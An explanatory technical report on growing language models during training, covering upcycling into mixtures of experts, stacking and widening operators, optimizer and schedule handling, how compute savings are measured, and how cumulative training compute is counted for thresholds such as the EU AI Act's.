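The simplest remedy is to add random noise to the copies, but the evidence for it is mixed. Komatsuzaki and colleagues found that small amounts had no effect and larger ones were harmful, and noise did not help in *OLMoE* either. Nakamura and colleagues, however, saw a benefit from adding noise to half of the weights in each block.

Drop-Upcycling starts each expert as a copy of the dense model's feed-forward layer, then replaces part of it. It picks a random half of the neurons independently for each expert and redraws the weights into and out of them from a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as the weights being replaced. The other neurons keep their trained weights. Any two experts share about a quarter of the dense model's feed-forward neurons, since each expert keeps a given neuron with probability ½.

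The comparison covers several methods on models with eight experts, two of which are selected for each token. The dense parents had trained on 1 trillion tokens, and each mixture then trained on another 500 billion. The table gives average scores on 12 Japanese and English benchmarks, and each column is labelled with the parent's size.

| Starting weights | 152 million | 1.5 billion | 3.7 billion |
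|---|---|---|---|
| Dense parent, before conversion | 13.3 | 32.5 | 38.7 |
| Mixture, all weights random | 16.6 | 34.5 | 40.1 |
| Mixture, exact copies | 17.9 | 37.4 | not tested |
| Mixture, copies with noise | 18.6 | 39.1 | not tested |
| Mixture, separately trained experts | 18.5 | 38.6 | not tested |
| Mixture, half of each expert redrawn | 19.7 | 40.3 | 44.4 |
| Mixture, every expert fully redrawn | 18.9 | 38.9 | not tested |

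The last row is the most surprising. Those models kept the parent's attention and embeddings but none of its feed-forward weights, and they still finished ahead of the models with exact copies. Over 500 billion tokens, starting with identical experts evidently hurt more than the copied knowledge helped. Shorter training favours copying, since Komatsuzaki and colleagues found that randomly initialized experts took a long time to catch up. Similarly, redrawing only 10% or 25% of each expert looked promising early in Nakamura and colleagues' runs, but redrawing 50% later overtook both.

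The separately trained experts come from a method called Branch-Train-MiX. Nakamura and colleagues trained three copies of the parent on Japanese, English and code, using 100 billion tokens for each, and combined their feed-forward blocks with the parent's. The extra 300 billion tokens gave the model a good start, but it then learned about as slowly as the model built from plain copies.

The largest Drop-Upcycling model has 18 billion parameters, of which 5.9 billion are active. It scored almost the same as a dense 13-billion-parameter model (44.4 against 44.5), and Nakamura and colleagues report that it needed about a quarter of the training compute. That figure covers only the mixture's own run, 2.0 × 10²² FLOP against 7.4 × 10²² for the dense model. Training the parent took another 2.7 × 10²² FLOP, and including that raises the share to 63%. The mixture also did better than a 3.7-billion-parameter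 dense model trained on 2.1 trillion tokens, which scored 41.1 and took 5.6 × 10²² FLOP, more than the mixture and its parent together.

### Splitting experts into smaller ones

Many recent models use large numbers of small experts, which gives the router more combinations to choose from. A full-size feed-forward block is too large for a small expert, so the developer has to split it. The block's output is the sum of its neurons' contributions, so however the developer divides the neurons into groups, the groups' outputs add up to the original output.

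*Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), on NVIDIA's training software, illustrates the method with four experts. The developer cuts the block into halves A and B, then copies both to get A₁, B₁, A₂ and B₂. If the router picked two experts at random, it might choose A₁ and A₂, and the output would lack B's contribution. The developer therefore creates random router weights for only half of the experts and duplicates them for the other half, so that A₁ and B₁ always have equal scores at the start, as do A₂ and B₂. The top two experts are then always one copy of A and one of B.

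He and colleagues call this virtual group initialization. They also scale the expert weights, because two equal routing weights that sum to 1 would otherwise give ½A + ½B, half of the parent's output. *Marco-MoE*, which also splits the parent's blocks before copying them, reports that such scaling reduced spikes in the loss but left the final loss about the same.

Ethan He and colleagues upcycled Nemotron-4 15B, an NVIDIA language model, and trained the result on 1 trillion tokens. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, while the dense model scored 65.3% after training on the same tokens. Shravan cites an earlier case, Qwen1.5-MoE. Its developers split the feed-forward blocks of a 1.8-billion-parameter model and matched the quality of a 7-billion-parameter dense model at about a quarter of the training cost.

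*SPRI* (2026) is meant for developers who cannot train the model for long after the conversion, when random changes to the weights may do more harm than good. It applies singular value decomposition to the parent's feed-forward weights and uses different parts of the result to make each expert distinct, so the differences come from what the parent learned rather than from noise.

### Upcycling or starting from scratch

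A mixture trained from random weights starts far behind an upcycled one but improves faster and eventually catches up. Estimates of when this happens vary widely. In Komatsuzaki and colleagues' T5 experiments, catching up took about 120% of the compute used to train the dense parent. *OLMoE* upcycled a 1-billion-parameter model that had trained on 2 trillion tokens, and the mixture trained from scratch caught up after about 500 billion tokens and was ahead by 600 billion.

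*OLMoE* gives this as 25% of the parent's compute, but that is the ratio of the token counts. The mixture ran two of its eight experts on every token, so with the proportions in the first table the compute ratio would be about 44%, still far below 120%. The two experiments used different architectures and routing methods, and *OLMoE*'s parent had trained on about 2,000 tokens per parameter. *OLMoE*'s developers suspect that weights so well suited to a dense model allow little exploration after the conversion.

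Liew and colleagues measured this effect directly, using dense parents with 15 million to 1 billion parameters. If D₁ is the number of tokens used to train the parent and D₂ the number used after the conversion, the loss follows

loss = A × D₁^(−α₁) × D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + constant

where A and the three α values are positive. The first power of D₁ is the head start: a better-trained parent gives a lower loss. The term α₃ log D₁ works in the opposite direction. It brings the exponent of D₂ closer to zero, so each further token helps less when the parent has trained for longer. The formula fitted the data better with this interaction than without it, though Liew and colleagues have no theoretical explanation for it.

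They then calculated a break-even point, D*. If the parent trains on D* tokens and the upcycled model on another D*, the upcycled model does only as well as a mixture trained from scratch on D* tokens, so the parent's training has brought no benefit. For a 1-billion-parameter parent and eight experts, D* is about 4 billion tokens, and it is smaller for larger parents. This number should not be used as a general cutoff, because Nakamura and colleagues' plain copies were still ahead of training from scratch after 500 billion tokens, with a parent that had trained on 1 trillion.

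Liew and colleagues found that, for a fixed total budget, someone without a dense model gets better results by training either a dense model or a mixture of experts from scratch than by training a dense model and then converting it. Upcycling is worthwhile when a dense model already exists, perhaps because somebody else trained it, and the budget for further training is fairly small.

Tao and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI decided against upcycling because they planned a training run far longer than the 500 billion tokens for which *OLMoE*'s upcycled model kept its lead, and they already knew what architecture they wanted. A converted model also inherits choices that its developers might now regret. *OLMoE*'s dense parent lacked a normalization step in attention and had started from a type of random weights that later proved less stable. The developers could have added the missing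 step, but they could not change the weights from which the parent had started.

Other developers do upcycle, though they often publish little about it. *OLMoE* names MiniCPM, Qwen2 and reportedly Mixtral as examples. Outsiders have also accused Huawei of deriving its Pangu Pro MoE from a Qwen model, which Huawei denies.

### Enlarging an existing mixture

A model that is already a mixture of experts can be enlarged by adding layers or experts. In *Beyond Sunk Costs*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025) did both, which they call orthogonal growth. They first trained a model with 17 billion parameters, 2.1 billion of them active, on about 600 billion tokens. Doubling its 28 layers gave a model with 35 billion parameters, which they trained on 300 billion tokens. They then doubled the experts in each layer from 96 to 192, which gave 70 billion parameters, and trained for a final 100 billion tokens.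 Average benchmark accuracy rose from 58.6% to 62.0% and then to 64.2%.

To add layers, they repeated each layer in place (1, 1, 2, 2, and so on) instead of stacking a second copy of the whole network on the first. Stacking had done better in earlier comparisons, but mostly with parents that had trained only briefly. In a well-trained model, the average size of the weights rises with depth, and stacking puts the small weights of layer 1 right after the large weights of the last layer. Wang and colleagues tested checkpoints from different points in the training of a 3-billion-parameter model and found that repeating in place began to do better once the parent had trained on about 20 tokens per active parameter, a common estimate of the most compute-efficient amount. Most released models have trained on far more tokens per parameter than that.

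When they added experts, they also doubled the number that the router selects, so this step increases the compute per token, as doubling the layers does. They copied each expert together with its router weights, so exact copies would always process the same tokens and get the same gradients, like the duplicated neurons in a widened layer. Adding noise at 1% of the weights' standard deviation was enough to separate the copies, and it raised accuracy by about one point over exact copying. Starting the new experts from random weights gave much worse results.

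The main result is a 10.6% relative gain (6.2 points) over a model trained from scratch with the same extra compute. This comparison leaves out the 7 × 10²¹ FLOP already used to train the parent. When Wang and colleagues fixed the total compute in their smaller experiments, growing the model was about as good as training from scratch, or slightly better. It did worse if they grew the model so late that little of the budget remained. They recommend using at least the same order of magnitude of compute after growth as before it.

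In *EMO*, Jin, Shi and colleagues (2026) planned from the start to add experts during a single training run of 1.92 trillion tokens. The model began with 8 experts, all active. The number of experts then doubled four times to 128, but the router still selected 8, so active parameters stayed at 1.1 billion while the total grew to 9.6 billion. The new experts had random weights, which worked here, perhaps because the model trained for hundreds of billions of tokens at most stages. The loss jumped after each expansion and recovered within about 10,000 steps.

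The 6ND rule gives the same compute, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, for this run and for one with 128 experts throughout, because the number of active parameters never changed. The growing model still used 10% fewer GPU-hours, because extra experts take up memory and require more communication between chips even when they add no arithmetic per token. With 4 billion active parameters, going from 8 to 128 experts made each training step take 1.72 times as long.

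The growing model finished with a loss of 1.017, 2.3% higher than the fixed model's 0.994. Jin and colleagues describe the two as comparable, but under Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, closing the gap would take roughly 1.6 times the compute. This estimate is rough because the law comes from dense models trained on other data, but it suggests that the saved GPU-hours may not make up for the higher loss.

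## Training after growth and the compute it saves

A growth operator supplies only the child's starting weights. The developer still has to choose when to stop training the parent, how much larger to make the child, what to do with the optimizer state and what learning rate to use. The compute saved depends on all of these choices, and published figures also depend on whether the researchers count the compute used to train the parent.

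### Two ways to count the saving

A saving only has a definite size at a fixed loss. Let C_scratch be the compute that a large model needs to reach that loss from random weights. Let C_child be the compute that the grown model needs after growth to reach the same loss, and C_parent the compute that went into the parent. Then

saving with the parent counted = C_scratch − (C_parent + C_child)

saving with the parent free = C_scratch − C_child

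Dividing either figure by C_scratch gives a percentage. Some papers report a speedup instead, which is C_scratch divided by the compute used with growth, minus 1. A 50% speedup is therefore a 33% saving.

In *Stacking Your Transformers*, Du, Luo and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters from scratch on 300 billion tokens. A second 7B model, made by stacking four copies of a shallower parent model, reached the same loss after 194 billion. The parent had a quarter of the layers and trained on 10 billion tokens, which took about as much compute as training the full-size model on 2.5 billion. The 194 billion figure includes the parent's training, so stacking saved 35.3% of the compute, or 36.2% if the parent's training is excluded.

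The two figures are close because the parent was trained so briefly. Suppose the parent had instead been a public model trained on 1 trillion tokens, and the child had still needed 191.5 billion tokens of its own. Training the parent would have used as much compute as training a model of the child's size on 250 billion tokens.

| Parent's training | Parent free | Parent counted |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion tokens (actual) | 36% saved | 35% saved |
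| 1 trillion tokens (hypothetical) | 36% saved | 47% more than from scratch |

The child of the hypothetical parent would have to reach the target loss within 50 billion tokens to break even. Counting the parent's training compute can also make a large difference in real cases. For the largest Drop-Upcycling model, it reduces the saving from 73% to 37%.

Someone who downloads a finished parent model can reasonably leave out the compute used to train it. A developer planning to train both the parent and the child has to count that compute, as does anyone who wants to know how much computation produced the child.

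### Preserving the loss and preserving the training dynamics

In *Staged Training for Transformer Language Models*, Shen, Walsh and colleagues (2022) treat growth as an operation on the whole training state, which includes the weights, the optimizer's running averages and the learning rate schedule. They require a growth operator to preserve both the loss and the training dynamics. It preserves the loss if the child starts at the parent's loss. It preserves the training dynamics if the child's loss then falls as quickly, per unit of compute, as the loss of a same-size model trained from scratch does after reaching that same loss.

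Suppose a small model reaches a loss of 3.5 after 10,000 steps, and a large model trained from scratch would reach it after 4,000. An ideal growth operator would turn the small model at step 10,000 into a large model that goes on learning as the one trained from scratch would from step 4,000. Preserving the loss is not enough to achieve this. If the operator copies neurons exactly, the grown model starts at a loss of 3.5, but under the conditions of Ma and colleagues' theorem it goes on learning exactly as the small model would have.

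Even when function preservation can be proved from an operator's formulas, the training dynamics have to be measured. Shen and colleagues tested a width operator and a depth operator on GPT-2 models. With both, the child's loss curve closely followed that of the model trained from scratch. The depth operator inserts identity layers by zeroing the normalization scale, a method that Wu and colleagues later showed fails in Llama models.

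If an operator has both properties, the size of the saving follows directly. Let ℓ be the loss at the moment of growth, and let C_small(ℓ) and C_large(ℓ) be the compute that each size needs to reach it from scratch. Growth replaces the second amount with the first, and everything afterwards costs the same as usual:

saving = C_large(ℓ) − C_small(ℓ)

The final loss does not appear in this formula, so growth provides a head start of fixed size, and the percentage saved shrinks as training continues. The table shows this decline in compute saved for children of two sizes, with the parent's compute counted. The middle column is close to the point where Shen and colleagues recommend stopping, because further training improves the model too little for the compute it uses.

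| Child | Short run | Recommended length | Longer run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, depth doubled | 37.0% | 11.0% | 6.1% |
| GPT-2 Large, depth doubled twice | 30.0% | 14.5% | 10.4% |
| GPT-2 Base, depth quadrupled at once | 18.8% | 10.1% | 6.4% |
| GPT-2 Base, depth doubled twice | 33.3% | 21.4% | 15.9% |

For GPT-2 Base, the three runs took 3,750, 7,000 and 11,000 steps. The percentages in the third row, 18.8%, 10.1% and 6.4%, correspond to 705, 707 and 704 of those steps, almost exactly the constant that the formula predicts. The other rows are less regular. For example, doubling the depth of GPT-2 Large saved the equivalent of 1,850 steps in the shortest run but only about 850 in the longest.

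The formula also gives the best time to grow, which is when the gap between C_large and C_small is widest. Until then, each FLOP improves the small model more than it would improve the large model at the same loss, and after that it improves the small model less. Shen and colleagues detect this point from the slope of the loss curve. They estimate the critical slope on small models and reuse it for larger ones, because scaling laws imply that this slope does not depend on model size. When they grew a model earlier or later, the child still followed the right curve but less compute was saved.

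### Optimizer state and learning rate

Adam moves each weight by the learning rate times m/√v, where m is a running average of the gradient and v is a running average of the squared gradient. In the middle of a run, gradients from successive batches partly cancel in m but not in v, so most steps are much smaller than the learning rate. If the developer resets both averages to zero, their next values come from a single batch. With Adam's usual bias correction, m/√v is then close to 1 or −1 for every weight, so the first step moves them all by about the full learning rate.

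Shen and colleagues saw large instabilities when they reset the optimizer's running averages of the gradients (m) and squared gradients (v), so they enlarge these averages along with the model's weights. Their widening operator halves the final layer's weights, which halves the gradients of some weights in the model. They therefore multiply the matching entries of m by 0.5 and those of v by 0.25. Both averages start at zero for inserted identity layers.

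Others copy the averages unchanged or discard them. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) describes models grown from the middle with MIDAS and LIDAS, in which each copied layer receives the original's running averages. This is safer for layers than for neurons, because a copied layer sits at a different position and receives different inputs, so it diverges from the original by itself. *Rethinking Normalization Placement for LLMs* (2026) instead resets the averages each time its model grows, from 3 to 6 to 9 layers, on the grounds that statistics from the shallower model would bias the deeper one. It also restarts the learning rate from a low value, which keeps updates small while Adam gathers new averages. The low learning rate may explain why a reset is workable there but was so disruptive for Shen and colleagues.

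The learning rate usually follows a schedule. After a short warmup, a cosine schedule lowers it gradually over the rest of the run. A warmup-stable-decay schedule holds it at its peak for most of the run and lowers it only near the end. A grown model is partly trained and partly new, so neither the beginning nor the end of a schedule suits all its parameters.

Shen and colleagues start the child at the point in the schedule where a model of its size would have reached the same loss, which is step 4,000 in the example above. They use small models to estimate the ratio between the two step counts. In their tests, restarting the whole schedule, as DeepMind did when it enlarged its Gopher models, made training less stable. *SPARKLING* gives old and new weights separate learning rates after widening. The old weights stay on the original schedule, while the rate for the new ones rises from the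 current value to a higher peak and then decays to the same minimum.

Keeping the learning rate low to protect the inherited weights can raise the final loss. In *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, Liew and Kato doubled the depth of a 100-million-parameter model by stacking, then trained it with the learning rate held constant at the parent's final value. It ended with a higher loss than a stacked model that repeated the parent's full learning rate schedule.

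### Four operators in one comparison

Earlier studies used different models, data and schedules, which made their savings hard to compare. Du and colleagues therefore sorted existing methods into four kinds and tested each for growing depth and for growing width. The tests used the same models as the earlier comparison with LiGO, growing them from about 400 million to 1.1 billion parameters. Training the parent and child together took as much compute as training a model of the larger size from scratch on 100 billion tokens.

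Some methods copy existing layers or split existing neurons, and others, such as LiGO, learn a map from the smaller model's weights to the larger model's. Others set some of the new weights to zero, or give the new parts random weights and hide them behind a mask that is gradually removed. The table shows the compute each method needed to match the loss of the model trained from scratch, including the compute used to train the parent.

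| How the new weights start | Added depth | Added width |
|---|---|---|
| Copied or split | 67% | 101% |
| Learned map | 67% | 118% |
| Partly zero | 68% | 122% |
| Random, behind a mask | 135% | 116% |

Adding depth saved about a third of the compute with every method except random weights, while adding width saved none with any method. Du and colleagues suspect that random weights did badly when adding depth because the method was designed for many small additions, not one large one. The model grown by copying layers also had the highest average score on seven benchmarks, 52.8 compared with 50.1 for the model trained from scratch.

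Du and colleagues then tested stacking on larger models. The parents again had a quarter of the child's layers and 10 billion tokens of training. With 3 billion parameters, stacking saved 33% of the compute at 180 billion tokens and 35% at 240 billion. With 7 billion, it saved 29% at 160 billion tokens and 35% at 280 billion. They also trained a 410-million-parameter model for 750 billion tokens to test whether the advantage would last. Stacking saved 35% at 400 billion tokens and 24% at 700 billion. They fitted a curve to the difference in loss and extended it to 8 trillion tokens, more than ten times the length of the actual run. The curve predicts that stacking would still be ahead at that point.

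To find the best time to grow, they stacked parents trained on 0, 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 billion tokens and compared the children at equal total compute. Stacking an untrained model was no better than ordinary training, so the repeated structure has no benefit in itself. Even 1 billion tokens of parent training helped considerably. Their formula for the best number of parent tokens d is

log₁₀ d = 0.88 × log₁₀ N + 163.27 / log₁₀ C − 5.74

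where N is the child's parameter count and C the total compute. For a model like Llama 2 7B, with 2 trillion tokens, C is about 8.4 × 10²² FLOP and d comes to 11 billion tokens. A parent with a quarter of the parameters would use only about 0.14% of the total compute. The formula comes from children with at most 3 billion parameters, and it has the odd consequence that a larger budget calls for a shorter parent run. For a model like Llama 3 8B, with 15 trillion tokens, it gives only 6.6 billion.

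Du and colleagues found that the best growth factor, the ratio of the child's parameters to the parent's, was between 2 and 4, and they recommend 4. A 2-layer parent still worked at a factor of 16, but a 1-layer parent gave worse results than training from scratch. Growing from 6 to 24 layers in one step gave an average accuracy 2.4 points higher than doubling twice. Shen and colleagues had mostly found two stages better than one, but they added identity layers instead of copies. Du and colleagues also found that repeating all six layers of a parent worked best, followed by repeating only the middle or back layers. Repeating only the first three was worse than training from scratch.

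This guidance suits a developer who plans the growth in advance. SOLAR and Falcon3-10B started from finished models, and Granite 34B Code started from a checkpoint about halfway through its parent's training run. Granite's parent had trained on more than 50 times the formula's recommended number of tokens, and Falcon's on more than 1,000 times that number, so a saving of a third is not a good estimate for such models.

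The size of the saving is also hard to explain by the head start from the parent's training. In the 7B comparison, training the parent on 10 billion tokens took as much compute as training the full-size model on 2.5 billion. A larger model normally needs no more tokens than a smaller one to reach a given loss, so the parent's training replaced at most 10 billion tokens of full-size training, a net saving of at most 7.5 billion. The reported saving is 106 billion. Either stacked models learn faster long after growth, or the model trained from scratch was a weak baseline.

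### The effect of an unfinished schedule

Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023) had already given a reason to suspect the baselines in *No Train No Gain*. Loss usually drops noticeably as the learning rate falls at the end of a run, and a model in the middle of its schedule hasn't had that drop yet. Suppose an ordinary model and a stacked one both train for 100,000 steps, but the stacked one finishes in 18 hours instead of 24 because its early steps take less compute. At hour 18, the stacked model has completed its schedule and looks better, but an ordinary run planned to end after 18 hours might have done just as well. Kaddour and colleagues found this flaw in several papers, including Gong and colleagues' original work on stacking.

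They therefore gave each method a fixed budget of 6, 12 or 24 hours, and lowered the learning rate so that it reached its minimum exactly when the time ran out. To make results from different machines comparable, they calculated training time as the number of steps multiplied by the time each step takes on a reference machine. The tests used a 16-layer BERT with 120 million parameters and T5-Base.

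| Model and test | Training | 6 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, GLUE | ordinary | 77.1 | 77.8 | 78.3 |
| BERT, GLUE | stacked | 76.8 | 78.4 | 79.4 |
| BERT, SuperGLUE | ordinary | 57.8 | 58.5 | 58.6 |
| BERT, SuperGLUE | stacked | 58.6 | 57.9 | 58.7 |
| T5, following instructions | ordinary | 34.2 | 38.3 | 39.5 |
| T5, following instructions | stacked | 38.9 | 39.2 | 38.9 |

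Kaddour and colleagues found that stacking was the only method they tested that consistently gave a lower training loss than the baseline, but the difference nearly vanished at 24 hours. For T5, stacking's test score was 4.7 points above the baseline's after 6 hours but 0.6 points below it after 24. They conclude that no method improved test scores at 24 hours. The GLUE scores fit that conclusion less well, since stacking's advantage there grew to 1.1 points, though the baseline's scores varied by about as much between runs.

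Du and colleagues cite this work and offer their run of 750 billion tokens as a partial answer. The run shows that the advantage can last through far more training than one chip can do in a day. It does not address the problem of schedules, because they planned long cosine schedules and stopped whenever other jobs needed the hardware, so neither the stacked models nor the baselines completed their learning-rate decay. Both would have improved if they had, and these runs do not show how much of the gap would have remained.

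Mallik and colleagues completed their training schedules in experiments on widening. They looked for the largest growth factor at which the child still outperforms a model trained from scratch. For children with about 135 million parameters, the limit for their own operator, shrink-zero-perturb, was about 7 at the smallest compute budget and 4.5 at the largest. For Net2Net, the limit fell from about 5 to 1, so no amount of widening helped at the largest budget. Net2Net lost its lead only near the end of the run, as the learning rate decayed, which is what Kaddour and colleagues would have predicted.

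These limits exclude the compute used to train the parent. When Mallik and colleagues included it, the limit fell to 1 at the two largest budgets, and growth no longer had an advantage. They recommend doubling the parameter count and expect benefits mainly in runs of up to 20 tokens per parameter, far fewer than most current models are trained on.

### Growing late from almost nothing

The largest savings in recent work come from doing nearly the opposite of what Du and colleagues advise. Bu (2025), in *Scaling depth capacity via zero/one-layer model expansion*, starts with a model that has one layer or none. A transformer with no layers has only the embedding and unembedding matrices, so it predicts the next token from the current one alone. Bu trains the small model for 80% of the planned steps, adds all the layers at once, and trains the full model for the remaining 20%.

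A GPT-2 style model with 60 layers and 7 billion parameters, grown in this way, finished with a loss less than 0.2% above that of the same model trained at full size throughout. The starting model with no layers had 150 million parameters. The compute relative to ordinary training is therefore about

0.8 × (0.15 / 7) + 0.2 ≈ 0.22

This saves 78% of the compute, after counting the compute used to train the parent. Under Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, making up a 0.2% difference in loss would take about 4% more compute. The saving is smaller for small models because the vocabulary matrices hold a larger share of their parameters. For a 12-layer model with 124 million parameters, the version with no layers already has 39 million, and the same calculation gives a saving of 55%.

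Bu's runs complete their schedules, with a learning rate that decays to zero. Bu also trained a full-size model from scratch, on a complete schedule, for the same number of steps as the grown model had after growth. The grown model reached a much lower loss, so the training before growth helped, even though the loss jumps sharply when the layers are added. This is close to the test Kaddour and colleagues asked for, but it matches the number of steps after growth, not the total compute. Training the starting model adds about 9% to the compute for those steps for the 7B model and more than doubles it for the 124M model.

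The learning rate schedule turned out to be crucial. Under warmup-stable-decay, a GPT model grown as late as 80% of the way through could still catch up with one trained at full size. Under a cosine schedule, growth began to fail at about 50%. Bu explains the difference with a bound from convex optimization, the theory of minimizing bowl-shaped functions. The extra loss caused by growing late is roughly

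(share of the summed learning rate used before growth) × (best loss of the small model − best loss of the large model)

plus a term that depends on how well the new layers start. After 80% of a cosine schedule that ends at zero, only about 1% of the summed learning rate remains for the child. Under Bu's other schedule, about 16% remains. Halfway through a cosine schedule the figure is about 18%, so the two schedules stop working at nearly the same value. A transformer's loss is not convex, but on this point the bound predicts the experiments well.

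Bu also tried growing the model in several stages and found no benefit over growing it once. New layers worked about equally well whether they started as random values or as copies. This result and the success of one-layer parents both conflict with the results of Du and colleagues, who used a different optimizer, a different schedule and a parent that trained for a much smaller part of the run. Bu's savings need confirmation on larger models. The experiments on newer architectures, such as Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, cover up to 2 billion parameters and suggest that growth makes training three to five times as efficient.

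Published runs above 7 billion parameters rarely include a fair comparison with training from scratch. Du and colleagues knew of only one large language model whose developers had used growth to speed up pretraining, the 101-billion-parameter FLM-101B, and its developers trained no counterpart from scratch. Wang and colleagues say that FLM-101B, SOLAR and LLaMA Pro all came with little technical analysis. They compared their own 70-billion-parameter mixture of experts with a counterpart trained from scratch, but did not count the compute used to train the parent.

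### Parents that have trained for too long

A developer who starts from a public model cannot choose how long the parent was trained. Liew and Kato studied how the length of the parent's training affects the child in more than 450 runs, with parents of 15 million to 1 billion parameters. They found that stacking and widening follow the same formula as upcycled mixtures of experts. In all three, a longer parent run gives the child a better start but reduces the benefit of each further token.

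Liew and Kato grew 500-million-parameter models to 1 billion parameters by stacking. With every parent they tried, the grown model was ahead early in training, but the model trained from scratch overtook the grown ones as training continued. The comparison counted only the tokens used after growth, which left out the compute spent training the parent. Including that compute would make growth look worse.

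Learning rate decay in the parent does not seem to be the cause, because parents taken from the stable part of the schedule showed the same pattern. Liew and Kato observed larger gradients in children of heavily trained parents. They suggest that such parents have settled into a steep region of the loss surface, which makes further optimization difficult.

The formula also predicts that, after enough tokens, a child of a briefly trained parent should overtake one whose parent trained for longer. To test this, they stacked a model with 15 million parameters and trained it on up to about 2,000 tokens per parameter, but the differences between the children became too small to tell from random variation. They did not see the crossover in the 1-billion-parameter model either.

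Bu's small models also train very long for their size, yet the grown models catch up. One possible reason is that nearly all of the child's layers are new in Bu's method, whereas a stacked child contains only weights that have already settled. No experiment has compared the two cases directly.

### Why growth might speed up learning

The head start that Shen and colleagues describe saves compute because early steps take less compute in a small model. The much larger savings reported by Du and colleagues and by Bu require the child to learn faster than an ordinary model of its size. *Stacking as Accelerated Gradient Descent* (Agarwal, Awasthi and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical reason why it might.

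They consider a model that grows by one block at a time. In the simplest version, the blocks' outputs add up. Let F_t be the function that the model computes with t blocks, so that the latest block contributes F_t − F_(t−1). If the next block starts at zero, training it amounts to ordinary gradient descent on the function:

F_(t+1) = F_t − η × (gradient at F_t)

where η is the step size. If the next block instead starts as a copy of the latest one, scaled by a factor β, the model has already moved before training begins:

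G_t = F_t + β × (F_t − F_(t−1))

F_(t+1) = G_t − η × (gradient at G_t)

These are the equations of Nesterov's accelerated gradient method, which continues in the direction of the previous step before calculating the next gradient. On suitable problems, gradient descent needs a number of steps proportional to κ, a measure of how unevenly the loss surface curves, while Nesterov's method needs a number proportional to √κ. Copying the last block has the same effect because the copy repeats the last improvement.

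In a residual network, each block works on the output of the one before, so the network is not a simple sum of independent blocks. Agarwal and colleagues show that the updates still closely resemble Nesterov's, and they prove a similar acceleration in a restricted case. Bu points out that the theory assumes a smooth and strongly convex loss, which a transformer does not have.

The theory fits Gong and colleagues' finding that copied layers learn faster than identity layers, but it fits the larger experiments poorly. A layer whose output matrices start at zero contributes nothing at first, so the theory predicts no acceleration. Yet in Du and colleagues' comparison, such layers saved 32% of the compute, and plain copies saved 33%. The theory also describes adding one block after another, while Du and colleagues got better results from growing the model in one large step. This kind of acceleration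 can therefore explain very little of the saving in their experiments.

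## Adding up compute when a model changes shape

Counting or ignoring the parent's training changes the measured saving from growth. It can also decide which side of a legal threshold a model falls on. Suppose a developer trains a model with 50 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens, enlarges it to 100 billion parameters and trains the larger model on another 12 trillion. By the 6ND rule, the two runs take

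first run: 6 × (50 × 10⁹) × (12 × 10¹²) = 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

second run: 6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (12 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Each run is below the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Together they come to 1.08 × 10²⁵, which is above it.

Counting compute one job at a time misses this total, because the second job includes the parent only as a file of starting weights. Copying those weights into a larger model takes almost no computation, so the growth step isn't noticeable in the count either.

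Applying the final model's size to all the training tokens also gives the wrong total, because it counts too much compute. The final model has 100 billion parameters, and it and its parent trained on 24 trillion tokens in total, which would give 6 × 10¹¹ × 2.4 × 10¹³ = 1.44 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is a third too high, because the first 12 trillion tokens trained a model half the size. The formula works only if each stage is calculated with the model's size at that stage.

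### FLM-101B

*FLM-101B* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes an English and Chinese language model that started training with 16 billion parameters and grew to 51 billion, then 101 billion. Each time, the team enlarged the saved checkpoint offline and loaded the result at the start of the next stage. A compute count kept separately for each job would restart from zero at that point. The compute figures below come from the 6ND rule.

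| Stage | Tokens | Days | Compute (FLOP) | Share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 billion parameters | 245.37 billion | 9.63 | 2.36 × 10²² | 46% |
| 51 billion parameters | 39.64 billion | 5.37 | 1.21 × 10²² | 23% |
| 101 billion parameters | 26.54 billion | 6.54 | 1.61 × 10²² | 31% |
| Total | 311.55 billion | 21.54 | 5.18 × 10²² | 100% |

The last stage, the only one at 101 billion parameters, accounts for 31% of the compute but under 9% of the tokens. Using the final model size for all the tokens would give 1.89 × 10²³ FLOP, about 3.6 times the actual total.

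Li and colleagues use a more detailed formula and get a total of 5.28 × 10²² FLOP, within 2% of the sum in the table. They report that all three stages ran on 192 Nvidia A800 chips, each averaging between 160 and 165 trillion operations per second. As another check, multiplying the chips' combined speed by the running times gives 5.8 × 10²² FLOP, 12% more than the 6ND rule gives, but the last stage's share is still 31%.

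They also report that growth cut the training time by 72%, from an estimated 76.74 days. That estimate is for training a 101-billion-parameter model from the start on the same number of tokens, so the 72% doesn't measure the saving at a fixed loss. The total in the table includes only work that the chips did, so it doesn't depend on such a comparison.

### Cumulative compute on a family graph

FLM-101B has a simple history, with one parent at each step. Other models have branches and mergers, so it helps to draw the history as a graph. Each checkpoint is a point. An arrow runs from one checkpoint to another if the second started from the first one's weights, and each training run's arrow carries the compute that the run used. Growth operations are arrows too, with a compute of practically zero. A model's cumulative compute is then

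cumulative compute = Σ C(r), summed over every distinct run r with a path to the model

Each training run counts once, however many copies of its weights end up in the child. SOLAR's developers joined two copies of Mistral 7B, but Mistral's developers had trained those weights only once. The same applies to an upcycled mixture-of-experts model that starts with 32 copies of each feed-forward block.

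Adding a child's own compute to its parents' cumulative totals works for FLM-101B, but it overcounts when two parents share an ancestor. The Branch-Train-MiX mixtures, for example, combined a dense parent trained on 1 trillion tokens with three copies of it that had each trained on another 100 billion. The dense training behind such a mixture covers 1.3 trillion tokens, but adding the four models' totals would give 4.3 trillion because the original run would count four times.

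A parent's training run counts only up to the checkpoint that the child grew from, as with Granite 34B Code. Training on side branches doesn't count either. Li and colleagues trained a version of their 16-billion-parameter model further on exam questions and other specialist material, but that extra training is excluded from FLM-101B's total because FLM-101B didn't grow from that version.

Some compute shapes a model without producing any weights that the model inherits. Before training their 16-billion-parameter model, Li and colleagues searched for a good learning rate and other settings on a model with fewer than 100 million parameters, then transferred the settings to the larger model. The graph has no arrow for this search, and the European Commission would probably leave it out too, because its guidelines exclude compute that improves a model only through lessons learned by humans.

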